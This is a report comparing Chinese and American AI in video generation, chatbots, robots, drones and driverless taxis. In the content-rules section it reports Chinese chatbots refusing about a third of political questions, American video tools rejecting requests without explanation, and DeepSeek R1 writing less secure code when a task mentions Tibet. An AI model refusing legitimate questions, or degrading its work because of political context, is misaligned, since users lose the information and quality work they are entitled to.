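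CapCut added safeguards for the foreign launch. Users can't make videos from images or clips containing real faces, and filters try to block protected characters. Each video also carries an invisible watermark, so ByteDance can identify it even after someone edits it or posts it elsewhere. Business customers can choose from more than 10,000 virtual people or get explicit permission from real people, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

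The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. It covers image and video models across TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, ByteDance's generation app. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* reported that the two sides gave few details. They announced guardrails, but neither side's statement mentioned payment or past training, so the memorandum may leave the MPA's complaint about training unresolved.

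### Where Chinese companies sell their models

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to foreign developers on 14 April through its cloud business, BytePlus. The service covered more than 100 countries but not the United States, even though Americans could already use the model in CapCut a week earlier. ByteDance probably treated CapCut and developer access differently because it can check what CapCut users make, but it doesn't run the products that developers build with the model.

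American developers can still use Seedance 2.0 through other companies. fal, which rents out access to AI models, offers it to any account from servers in the United States, according to its sales page, *Seedance 2.0 API*. Customers need separate approval to use faces or certain protected material. Legal risk has therefore changed who sells Seedance to American developers without keeping it out of the country.

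MiniMax has a harder problem with H3, because it can't filter what people make with weights they have downloaded. H3's standard licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which together produce nearly half of the world's economic output.

In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax blames the American exclusion on its litigation with the Hollywood studios and the other three on unsettled rules for AI video. It still sells H3 worldwide through its own servers, where it can filter requests. Companies in the excluded places can apply for a licence if they commit to similar controls, and MiniMax describes the exclusions as temporary.

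A user in the same discussion pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded places from downloading H3, so mainly companies will obey the licence. Companies are also the customers most likely to pay, so MiniMax loses some of the influence and support business that open weights are supposed to bring, even if hobbyists ignore the restriction.

### Did looser rules give China its lead in video?

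People who think copyright and content rules affect who leads usually have one of two effects in mind. Chinese companies may have trained on more films and television because they feared lawsuits less, or their models may refuse fewer requests.

Some experts told the Financial Times that Chinese companies had been more aggressive in using copyrighted material. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) argues that weak copyright enforcement can make more data available and lower the cost of collecting it. It cites the US Trade Representative's 2025 report on widespread online piracy in China, but adds that the report doesn't show what any particular model was trained on.

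American companies have also trained on disputed material. Anthropic's pirated library is the best-documented case. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and 404 Media reported the same year that Runway had collected thousands of YouTube videos for its video model. Google can draw on YouTube directly. Asia Society notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released their image and video models.

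The timing doesn't fit a simple legal explanation either. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the lead in Arena's video rankings passed from American companies to Chinese ones and back to Google, but China's copyright law didn't change. Seedance 2.0 reached first place in May, after ByteDance had added its filters, although the version Arena tested may not have had all of CapCut's restrictions.

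Customers seem to prefer tools that refuse fewer requests. Ben Chiang, whose company Director AI makes cartoons and short dramas, told the Financial Times that American tools would "constantly run into errors" and reject requests without further explanation. A studio that often has to rewrite its prompts may switch to a Chinese model even if the American clips look equally good.

But refusals probably don't explain the rankings. If they did, Chinese models should do best on Arena, where users can ask for whatever they like and some will ask for film characters. Instead, Google led Arena for much of 2026, and Chinese models do better on Artificial Analysis, which writes its own prompts and can avoid requests that a strict model would reject. Google also ranks at or near the top of both boards, so a company with tight content controls can make an excellent model.

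Looser enforcement has therefore probably done more to help Chinese companies release products quickly and win customers than to improve their models. An effect on training data is harder to rule out, because neither country's leading companies publish a full list of the data they used.

### What political rules cost Chinese chatbots

Content rules work against Chinese developers in language models. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that could undermine state power or national unity. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Article 2 exempts models that aren't offered to the public in China, so the rules mainly burden domestic consumer services.

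A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and infringement. The 2024 text also requires at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics. Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful.

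The registration process hasn't kept many companies out. Regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. But registration takes staff and time, and a company that retrains its model often has to keep checking new versions.

Several studies have measured how content rules affect models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre has an interest in the comparison, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

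These controls may also make a model worse at other work, but this is less clear. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek's R1 on programming tasks in 2025. About 19% of the code had serious security flaws when the request contained no sensitive terms. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had caused the difference by accident, but it could not examine the training process to check.

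In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about sensitive Chinese topics. It reported that the new version, R1 1776, was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. This is evidence that the controls had not badly damaged R1's general ability, because removing them should otherwise have produced a clear improvement.

Political refusals can explain only a small part of the American lead in chat. If a Chinese model were otherwise as good as its rival but lost every vote on sensitive questions, and these made up 1% of prompts, its win rate would be 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%, which would put it about 3.5 Elo points behind. Even if 5% of prompts were sensitive, it would be about 17 points behind, less than half of the 39-point gap in late November. The share on Arena is probably nearer to 1%, since most people ask chatbots about work, study and everyday problems.

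China's content rules may matter more to foreign buyers than to voters. A company that wants a chatbot for news or education may reject a model that avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, however good it is at other things. Open weights reduce this problem because buyers can retrain the model, as Perplexity did, but many lack the skill and money to do so.

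## Who leads in robots, driverless cars and drones, and why?

*Embodied AI* is AI that controls a physical machine such as a robot, a car or a drone. China leads in making and using these machines. Its factories install nine times as many robots a year as American ones, and Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots and civilian drones. American developers pioneered much of the software that controls robots, but Chinese models have caught up on at least one shared test. The largest driverless taxi operator is American, but China has more large operators.

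### Factory robots

Most working robots are mechanical arms that weld, lift or place parts in a factory. They mainly repeat programmed movements and need little AI, but they show how much experience a country has with robots.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. China's electronics industry installed 96,400 and its carmakers 78,900, as Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports.

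China's lead as a maker of these robots is smaller than its lead as a buyer. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about a third of the world total, not counting their exports. Their share of the Chinese market fell from 57% to 55% because foreign suppliers' sales there grew faster.

The ranking changes again if one counts robots per factory worker. The United States leads China on that measure, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), because Chinese factories employ so many more people.

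### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms, and usually walks on two legs, although some counts include robots on wheels. The table shows shipments by maker. The 2026 figures come from Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research company.

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,168 | About 9,700 |
| Unitree (China) | 5,511 | More than 7,000 |
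| Galbot (China) | Not available | More than 1,100 |
| UBTECH (China) | 1,079 (full-size robots sold) | About 1,000 |
| Leju (China) | Not available | 650 |
| Tesla and Figure (United States) | A few hundred or fewer each | Below the top five, so fewer than 650 each |

The 2025 figure for AgiBot is an estimate by the research firm Omdia, reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). Fortune (2026) also cites Omdia for the two American companies' figures. The figures for Unitree and UBTECH come from company filings, summarised in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

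Even one company's total depends on whether one counts robots built, shipped or sold. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. Sales were lower than shipments partly because some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year.

Totals for the whole industry differ far more. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compared three counts for the first half of 2026, and two more have appeared since.

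| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | More than 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| A national humanoid robotics industry group (China) | More than 40,000 by Chinese companies |

The highest count is twice the lowest, and the two highest come from Chinese industry groups with an interest in reporting large numbers. 廖 notes that the report that gave the 40,000 figure didn't disclose its method for counting shipments.

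Reports citing IDC also give different figures for China's share of humanoid robot shipments. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives 95%, while *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives 77.9%, or just over 19,000 robots. The shares may differ because Chinese companies made 95% of the robots and buyers in China took 77.9%. Either share is large enough to put China in the lead despite the disagreement about totals.

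Growth has continued since the summer. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, which brings its total for the year to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 in the whole year.

### What customers buy humanoids for

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment and performances, or for research and recording training data. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors or running unstaffed pharmacies, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses.

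If those shares apply to 22,000 robots, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses around the world in six months. In 2025, China installed ordinary industrial robots at about 44 times that rate.

Many Chinese event companies rent out AgiBot's small X2 to dance or greet guests, and universities buy Unitree's G1, which started at $16,000 when it came out in 2024. UBTECH sells larger robots to car and electronics factories. Its full-size humanoids brought in about 820 million yuan in 2025, including services, or roughly 760,000 yuan ($113,000) per robot.

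IDC (2026) also found that demonstrations dominate, with more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to conflict with this, as it reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of the 19,100 robots counted. But "commercial" can include shops, exhibitions and rented performers, so the two breakdowns may describe much the same robots.

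Factory robots make up a larger share of revenue than of units sold because they cost more. Manufacturing accounted for 17% of humanoid robot revenue in 2025, compared with 26% for entertainment and 22% for data production, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

Forecasters expect factory work to become the main use of humanoid robots soon. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehouses made up 18% in early 2026, so that share would have to quadruple in about a year. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. In August, Counterpoint made a more cautious forecast that service and industrial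 uses would overtake entertainment and data over the next five years.

### Why China builds robot bodies cheaply

The main cost of a humanoid robot is its joints, and even a small humanoid has more than 20. Each joint needs an *actuator*, a unit that combines a motor, a gear, a position sensor and control electronics. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so the gear reduces the speed and increases the force. With a 100-to-1 gear, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with almost 100 times the force, since some is lost to friction. Strong magnets, usually made with the rare-earth metal neodymium, let the motor be small enough to fit inside an elbow.

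Robots need many of the same parts as electric cars and phones, including motors, magnets, batteries, cameras and sensors. China makes most of the world's electric cars and batteries, and about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. Chinese robot companies can therefore buy from suppliers whose sales to a much larger industry already cover their costs. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a US House committee in April, called this overlap an advantage that American companies may struggle to match when they try to mass-produce.

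Nearby suppliers also speed up design. If a robot's knee overheats, its engineers need a new gear or motor before it can walk again. A team that gets each new part in three days can test ten versions while another team waits a month for one part from overseas.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, a humanoid robot Tesla showed in late 2023, would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them.

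If the robot works 4,000 hours a year, or two shifts, and lasts three years, the extra $85,000 raises the cost of its parts from $3.80 an hour with Chinese suppliers to $10.90 without them. If it works at half a person's speed, matching one hour of a person's work costs twice as much, about $7.70 or $21.80. An American factory worker earns roughly $30 an hour, so the robot with Chinese parts leaves plenty of money for repairs, software and profit, while the other leaves little. The working hours, lifetime and speed are assumptions, and Morgan Stanley's figures are estimates for one model. The gap will shrink if suppliers elsewhere start producing in large numbers.

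Carmakers use Chinese bodies even for American software. Waymo fits its own computers and sensors to vans from Zeekr, a Chinese manufacturer.

### Government support and local buyers

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 names embodied AI as a target industry. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the aim as moving AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth. Chan adds that a new $138 billion national venture capital fund targets embodied AI, among other technologies.

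The IFR's president credits China's ten-year-old national robotics strategy with modernising the country's industry. The strategy's effect is hard to isolate, because factories would have bought many robots anyway as wages rose and workers became harder to find.

Chinese humanoid makers find willing customers in China. The carmakers Xiaomi and Nio have tried humanoids on their assembly lines. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and Galbot has tested a robot at CATL, the battery maker. Pilots like these let robot companies find out what breaks.

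Some of the demand for robots depends on the government. Chan says local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data, and Leju's robots already work in several such laboratories. Public money for data therefore also raises the shipment figures. If the laboratories buy fewer robots once they have enough, a large part of the market could shrink before factories are ready to make up for the lost demand.

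### Drones

China's lead is probably strongest in civilian drones. Most recent estimates put the world market share of DJI, a company in Shenzhen, at 70% or more. A small drone consists mainly of motors, a battery, a camera and a radio, so drone makers benefit from the same suppliers as phone and robot makers.

DJI leads in drones partly because of cheap parts, but also because it writes its own software for steady flight, obstacle avoidance and camera control. These are well-defined problems, and a company can test its solutions thousands of times a day. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a more open-ended task and harder to test this way.

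China is also ahead in everyday use in some places. According to Brookings, delivery drones and driverless delivery vehicles are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai. American companies such as Zipline and Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, also deliver by drone. The United States restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025, so DJI's share of the world market is a poor guide to what Americans will be able to buy.

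### How software controls a robot

A robot has to turn camera images and a person's requests into joint movements. Many developers now use a *vision-language-action model* for this. They usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, so it can recognise a cup before it has moved an arm, and then train it on recordings of robots at work.

The model receives the camera images, the instruction and the current position of each joint, and produces a short series of target positions. π0, a 2024 model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, plans one second of movement at a time, in 50 steps. For a robot with two arms and 14 moving parts, each plan contains 700 numbers. π0 produces them by removing noise from random numbers, as a video model does to make a clip. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model plans again.

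Large models are slow, but a robot holding an egg has to react within milliseconds. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, handled this in its 2025 system, Helix, by using two models. One with 7 billion weights interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and another with 80 million weights adjusts the joints 200 times a second.

The table compares early models from five developers. The data figures are the developers' own.

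| Developer | Model | Robot data used in training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence (United States) | π0, October 2024 | About 10,000 hours | Open |
| Figure (United States) | Helix, February 2025 | About 500 hours | Closed |
| Google (United States) | Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | A year of recordings from two-armed robots | Closed |
| Nvidia (United States) | GR00T N1, March 2025 | Real recordings, videos of people and 780,000 simulated attempts | Open |
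| AgiBot (China) | GO-1, March 2025 | About 3,000 hours, with more than a million attempts | Open |

American developers moved first, and in April 2026 Chan still described Physical Intelligence and Google as pioneers of the best robot models. Nvidia gives its model away and sells the chips that robots and their developers need. Chinese companies are updating their models quickly too. In August, Counterpoint reported that AgiBot planned to launch a successor model, GO-3, in the autumn. Developers have also begun to combine these systems with *world models*, which draw on video generation to predict how a scene will change after an action.

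### Why robot data are scarce

Chatbot developers can collect trillions of words that people have already written, but there is no comparable record of how people move their arms and fingers, so robot companies have to produce most of their own data. They usually do this by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. An hour of recording takes at least an hour of someone's work and an hour of a robot's time.

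π0's 10,000 hours contain about 1.8 billion time steps at 50 steps a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on around 8,000 times as many tokens. A time step and a token aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale explains why a model that writes good essays can come from the same year as a robot that struggles with a dishcloth.

Data from one robot may also be of limited use to another. A recording from an arm with seven joints and a simple gripper doesn't include the finger movements that a humanoid with five-fingered hands needs to learn.

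Chinese developers and local governments have responded by building large data-collection centres. AgiBot's centre in Shanghai covers more than 4,000 square metres, with mock-ups of homes, shops and factories. For its public data set, operators used 100 identical robots to record over a million attempts at 217 tasks. The data match the robots AgiBot sells, and the operators can repeat difficult movements until they have enough examples.

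American companies also use teleoperation, but some have looked for ways to collect data without a robot. Generalist, an American start-up, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, mostly from people using handheld or wearable devices at home and at work. A centre with 100 robots, each producing six usable hours a day, would need 450 days to record that much.

More hours don't necessarily make better data. A person wearing a device moves differently from a robot, and developers have to correct for that. But recordings from thousands of real homes are far more varied than those from a set of mock kitchens. In 2025, Physical Intelligence found that its next model, π0.5, could clean rooms in homes that were not in its training data after learning from about 100 others. That result supports the American emphasis on variety. China's centres may be better suited to factory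 work, where the surroundings change little and accuracy matters more.

Nvidia uses simulation to generate training data for robots. It generated the 780,000 attempts for GR00T N1, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of demonstrations, in 11 hours, and reported that adding them to real data improved performance by 40%. Simulation works less well for soft or slippery things, such as cloth and food, because their behaviour is hard to calculate.

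### Testing the models against each other

Developers' own videos are poor evidence of what their robots can do, since a company can film a task twenty times and publish the one success. A fair test compares different models on the same robots, with the same tasks and starting positions.

RoboChallenge, which the Chinese robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, comes close to this. Its first set of tests has 30 tabletop tasks, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth and plugging in a network cable. Developers receive recordings of each task to train their models, which then control RoboChallenge's robots over the internet and attempt each task ten times.

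In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, took first place by succeeding in about 50% of its 300 attempts. The previous leader, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had succeeded in about 43% of its 300. This lead of just under eight points could be luck, because the margin of error on the difference is about eight points.

Even a tie is evidence that Chinese developers had caught up with the best open American model on these tasks. But it doesn't show they had caught up with every American developer, because Google and Figure keep their models closed and did not take part. Dexmal also develops robot models, so the test isn't fully independent.

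RoboArena, a project by American universities, compares robot models by blind vote, as preference boards do for chatbots. The two models in each comparison take turns controlling the same robot. The first round, in 2025, collected more than 600 comparisons from seven institutions and showed that blind testing also works for robots. But the models came mainly from American developers, so the results can't show which country leads.

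A success rate of 50% also helps explain why so few humanoids work in factories. A station that handles one part every 20 seconds handles 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. Even a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about 14 times a shift, and a person would have to deal with each failure. By contrast, a company preparing a dance show can practise a fixed routine until it works. The first country to make robots reliable enough for ordinary work will gain more from that than from a few extra points on a test.

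### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis depend on both hardware and software, and neither country is clearly ahead. Waymo, the largest operator, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It doesn't publish its fleet by city, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). After opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, it offered rides to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

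Waymo's closest Chinese rival is Baidu's Apollo Go, which covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026 and was present in 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo's cars drive more than twice as far, about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable. Apollo Go's 30 cities seem to include some where it is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Its distance figure covers all autonomous driving, which may include trips with a safety operator in the car.

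China has more large driverless taxi companies than the United States. Pony.ai had more than 1,000 driverless taxis at the end of 2025 and planned to have over 3,000 a year later. WeRide passed 1,000 in January 2026. Both also operate abroad. In the United States, Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Brookings ranks Tesla with Waymo among the world leaders in autonomous driving, mainly for its technology rather than its number of rides.

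Ride figures also favour Waymo over any one rival. It completed 4.08 million rides in California alone in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides across all of Apollo Go's cities in the last quarter of 2025. Apollo Go is still growing, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% from the second quarter to the third.

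Adding cars hasn't immediately brought Waymo more passengers. The total distance its cars drove in California rose by 18% in the third quarter while rides fell by 3%, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving had left cars badly distributed. Rides recovered in September to a record of about 357,000 a week.

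Stumpf cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Reaching the first target would require adding about 400 cars a week from late October, which looks difficult. Cheap vehicles should help Chinese companies expand. Baidu priced its RT6 taxi at a little over 200,000 yuan, or less than $30,000, when it introduced the car in 2024.

### Permits and safety records

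Governments in China and the United States have different ways of deciding where driverless taxis may operate. American states make their own rules. California requires a company to get permission from the motor vehicle department to run cars without drivers, and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties. The area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts (small districts used for statistics) to 6,298, although Waymo will need time to offer rides in all of them.

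Chinese cities grant most permits for driverless cars. A company usually starts with a safety operator in a limited zone, then removes the operator, then charges fares and extends the zone. Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with no safety operator in the car in August 2022. A city that wants the industry can approve a company quickly, but the company has to repeat much of the process in the next city.

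California also makes companies publish data, which lets outsiders check their claims. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though it drove more. Its rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest of the seven quarters for which the commission has published data in this form. The count includes any contact, however minor. Waymo's driverless cars still get help from remote staff, who assisted them 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides.

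Baidu says Apollo Go has an excellent safety record over more than 390 million kilometres, but there is no public count of its collisions comparable to Waymo's. Apollo Go may be just as safe, but foreign regulators and passengers have less evidence to judge it by.

Distance matters because serious crashes are rare. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. At their present pace, that would take Waymo 15 months and Apollo Go about three years. A company that has driven further can therefore show sooner that its cars are safe, which makes it easier to win permits and drive further.

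The two countries' services have had few chances to compete directly, partly because American rules keep Chinese cars with connected software off American roads. They may compete in London, where Apollo Go is testing with Uber and Lyft, and where Waymo announced in 2025 that it would offer its own service. The same regulators would then see both companies' cars on the same streets.

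## Does a lead in one area carry over to others?

A lead in one area helps in another when both need the same skill and rivals can't easily get that skill elsewhere. Skill in video could carry over to world models and then to robots, which would favour China, while skill in language and coding could carry over to nearly everything else, which would favour the United States. Some evidence supports each possibility, but by December 2026 neither had clearly given a country the lead in a distant area such as robots.

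### From video to world models

A video generator turns a request into a clip that only has to look right. A world model takes the current scene and an action, such as moving a gripper five centimetres to the left, and has to show what would happen. A robot could use the model to simulate ten ways of picking up a glass, then carry out one that doesn't knock it over.

Catherine Thorbecke argued in Bloomberg Opinion, as summarised by The Next Web, that a lead in video generation could carry over to robotics. To make a convincing clip, a model has to learn roughly how things move and what causes what, and a robot needs the same knowledge. China already builds most of the world's humanoid robots, so a lead in models with this knowledge, known as world models, would give it the software for them. In February 2026 Asia Society called Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 early "world model engines", partly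 because they keep scenes coherent and characters consistent. But a character can keep the same face throughout a clip in which a ball falls upwards, so consistency is weak evidence that a model has learned physics.

Western companies are trying this too. Runway already sells a simulator to robotics and self-driving companies, which would rather test actions in software than in the real world.

### Good pictures, poor physics

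According to The Next Web, OpenAI's research on Sora found that larger video models learned to keep scenes consistent in three dimensions and keep track of objects that left the frame. They still got basic events wrong, such as glass shattering. Breaking glass is hard to model because one object becomes many within a few frames. Viewers may enjoy the clip even if the pieces don't add up to the original glass.

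*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested six video models on 600 prompts, about 30% of which involved robots or similar machines. For most of the physical tests, other programs measured the depth, position or speed of objects in each ten-second clip and checked the results against physical laws. For example, if a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits a still ball of the same mass and stops dead, the second ball should leave at no more than 2 metres per second. A speed of 3 metres per second would violate conservation of momentum.

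The table shows four of the models, with scores out of 100 for clips made from text.

| Model | Following the prompt | Picture quality | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 (Alibaba) | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |

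Seedance 2.5 scored highest on both following prompts and mechanics, which mildly supports the idea that video models can lead to world models. But it scored 27 points higher than Wan 2.1 on following prompts, only five points higher on mechanics and about the same on motion. Wan 2.2 followed prompts better than Wan 2.1 but did worse on mechanics. Developers have therefore made much more progress on giving users what they ask for than on the physics a robot would need.

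The points in different columns aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers set the thresholds that turn each measurement into a score. They also didn't test Google's models, so the results can't show whether China or the United States is ahead in physics.

### What Veo 3 could do without special training

The most encouraging evidence for the video route comes from Google. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction and examined the eight-second clips it produced. They analysed 18,384 videos, covering tasks the model was not trained for, such as outlining objects, simulating tool use and solving puzzles.

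In one test, a video model had to show a red circle moving through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Google's Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released only months earlier. Veo 3 also outlined the edges of objects fairly well, scoring 0.77 against 0.90 for the best specialised program. These results suggest that a model can gain general visual skills by learning to make video, much as chatbots gained many skills by learning to predict text.

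Robots need more reliability than this. A robot reaching for a real glass gets only one attempt, and if all the mazes were equally hard, a 78% chance of success within ten attempts would mean about one success in seven on a single attempt. Veo 3's success rate at completing symmetrical patterns also differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of the prompt. The researchers did not test any real robots, and they judged many of the clips from their own company's model themselves.

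Some of the skill may also have come from the language model that Google's service uses to rewrite each request. The researchers think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture, so the video model must have contributed there.

### Robots that learn from generated video

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains why video is harder to generate for robots than for viewers. Besides being plausible, a clip for a robot has to match the robot's actions and help it choose what to do next. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) examines how a model can fail by showing a believable future that doesn't follow from the robot's movement.

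Video models can produce training data, which robot companies lack. In *DreamGen* (2025), Nvidia researchers adapted a video model to a humanoid robot and used it to generate clips of the robot doing tasks that nobody had recorded. Another program estimated the joint movements in each clip, and the researchers trained the robot on the results. The real robot's success rate on new behaviours rose from about 11% to 43% in a familiar setting and from zero to about 29% in new ones.

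*VAG* (2026) describes a model that generates the video and the matching movements together, so no separate program is needed to infer the movements. The researchers used its output to pretrain Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In real-world tests, this version performed better than the ordinary π0.5 when the researchers moved an object or changed its colour.

Other researchers let a video model control the robot directly. Nvidia's DreamZero, described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's movements at the same time. It has 14 billion weights and updates its plan about seven times a second. Nvidia reported that DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new places. *GreenWAM* (2026) adapts one world model to 20 families of robots and runs a faster version of it on a real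 humanoid.

The approach is still immature. *Action Images* (2026) reports good results from a video model that controls a robot arm, but the system doesn't yet work in a closed loop, checking its surroundings and correcting its movements as it goes. Without this, a robot will miss a cup if someone moves it while the robot is reaching for it.

A company can build a useful world model for robots without a leading video generator, because the model doesn't have to generate video. Meta was not among the leaders in video generation in 2025, when it released V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video to predict a compressed description of what happens next instead of the images themselves. After training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robots to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with a success rate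 of 65% to 80%.

### Do the best video companies have the best robots?

Google is the only company with a strong position in both video and robot control. Google DeepMind's products include video models, a world model called Genie that generates interactive scenes, and Gemini Robotics. Its sister company Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had built a driving simulator on Genie 3. The simulator can create rare events that test cars may never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This American example is the clearest case of video technology helping to develop a working machine.

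It is harder to tell whether the Chinese video companies' strength carries over to robots. ByteDance reported in 2025 that its robot model GR-3 beat π0, but it ran the tests itself. Spirit AI and Physical Intelligence, which came first and second on the shared RoboChallenge test in January, specialise in robots and don't appear in the video rankings. No public test has compared Google's, ByteDance's and the specialists' models on the same robots, so we can only say that good video models haven't been necessary for good robot control.

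Open weights also make a country's lead in one area less likely to carry over to others. The American company Nvidia built its robot software DreamZero on Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model from China's Alibaba. China would gain more from its position in video if its companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba has done with Wan 3.0. Even then, American robot companies could use video models from Google or Runway.

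### General models in specialist areas

Strength in language and coding has already carried over to several other areas. Google lists Gemini Omni, its leading video model, next to its general Gemini models and puts the older Veo under "specialized models". This suggests that Google now treats video as one skill of a general model, although the list doesn't show how much of Omni comes from the language model.

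Language models have also begun to make video without generating footage. In November, the columnist Hu Jingjie described how Claude Opus 5.5 can make a promotional film from a written description by writing code, finding material, adding a voice and animating the result. One user made a promotional video for a start-up this way for $2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate the 3D programs Blender and Unreal Engine. When the video creator Nate Herk gave it one open-ended instruction, it researched and wrote a YouTube video, cloned a voice for the narration, added a digital presenter and edited the result.

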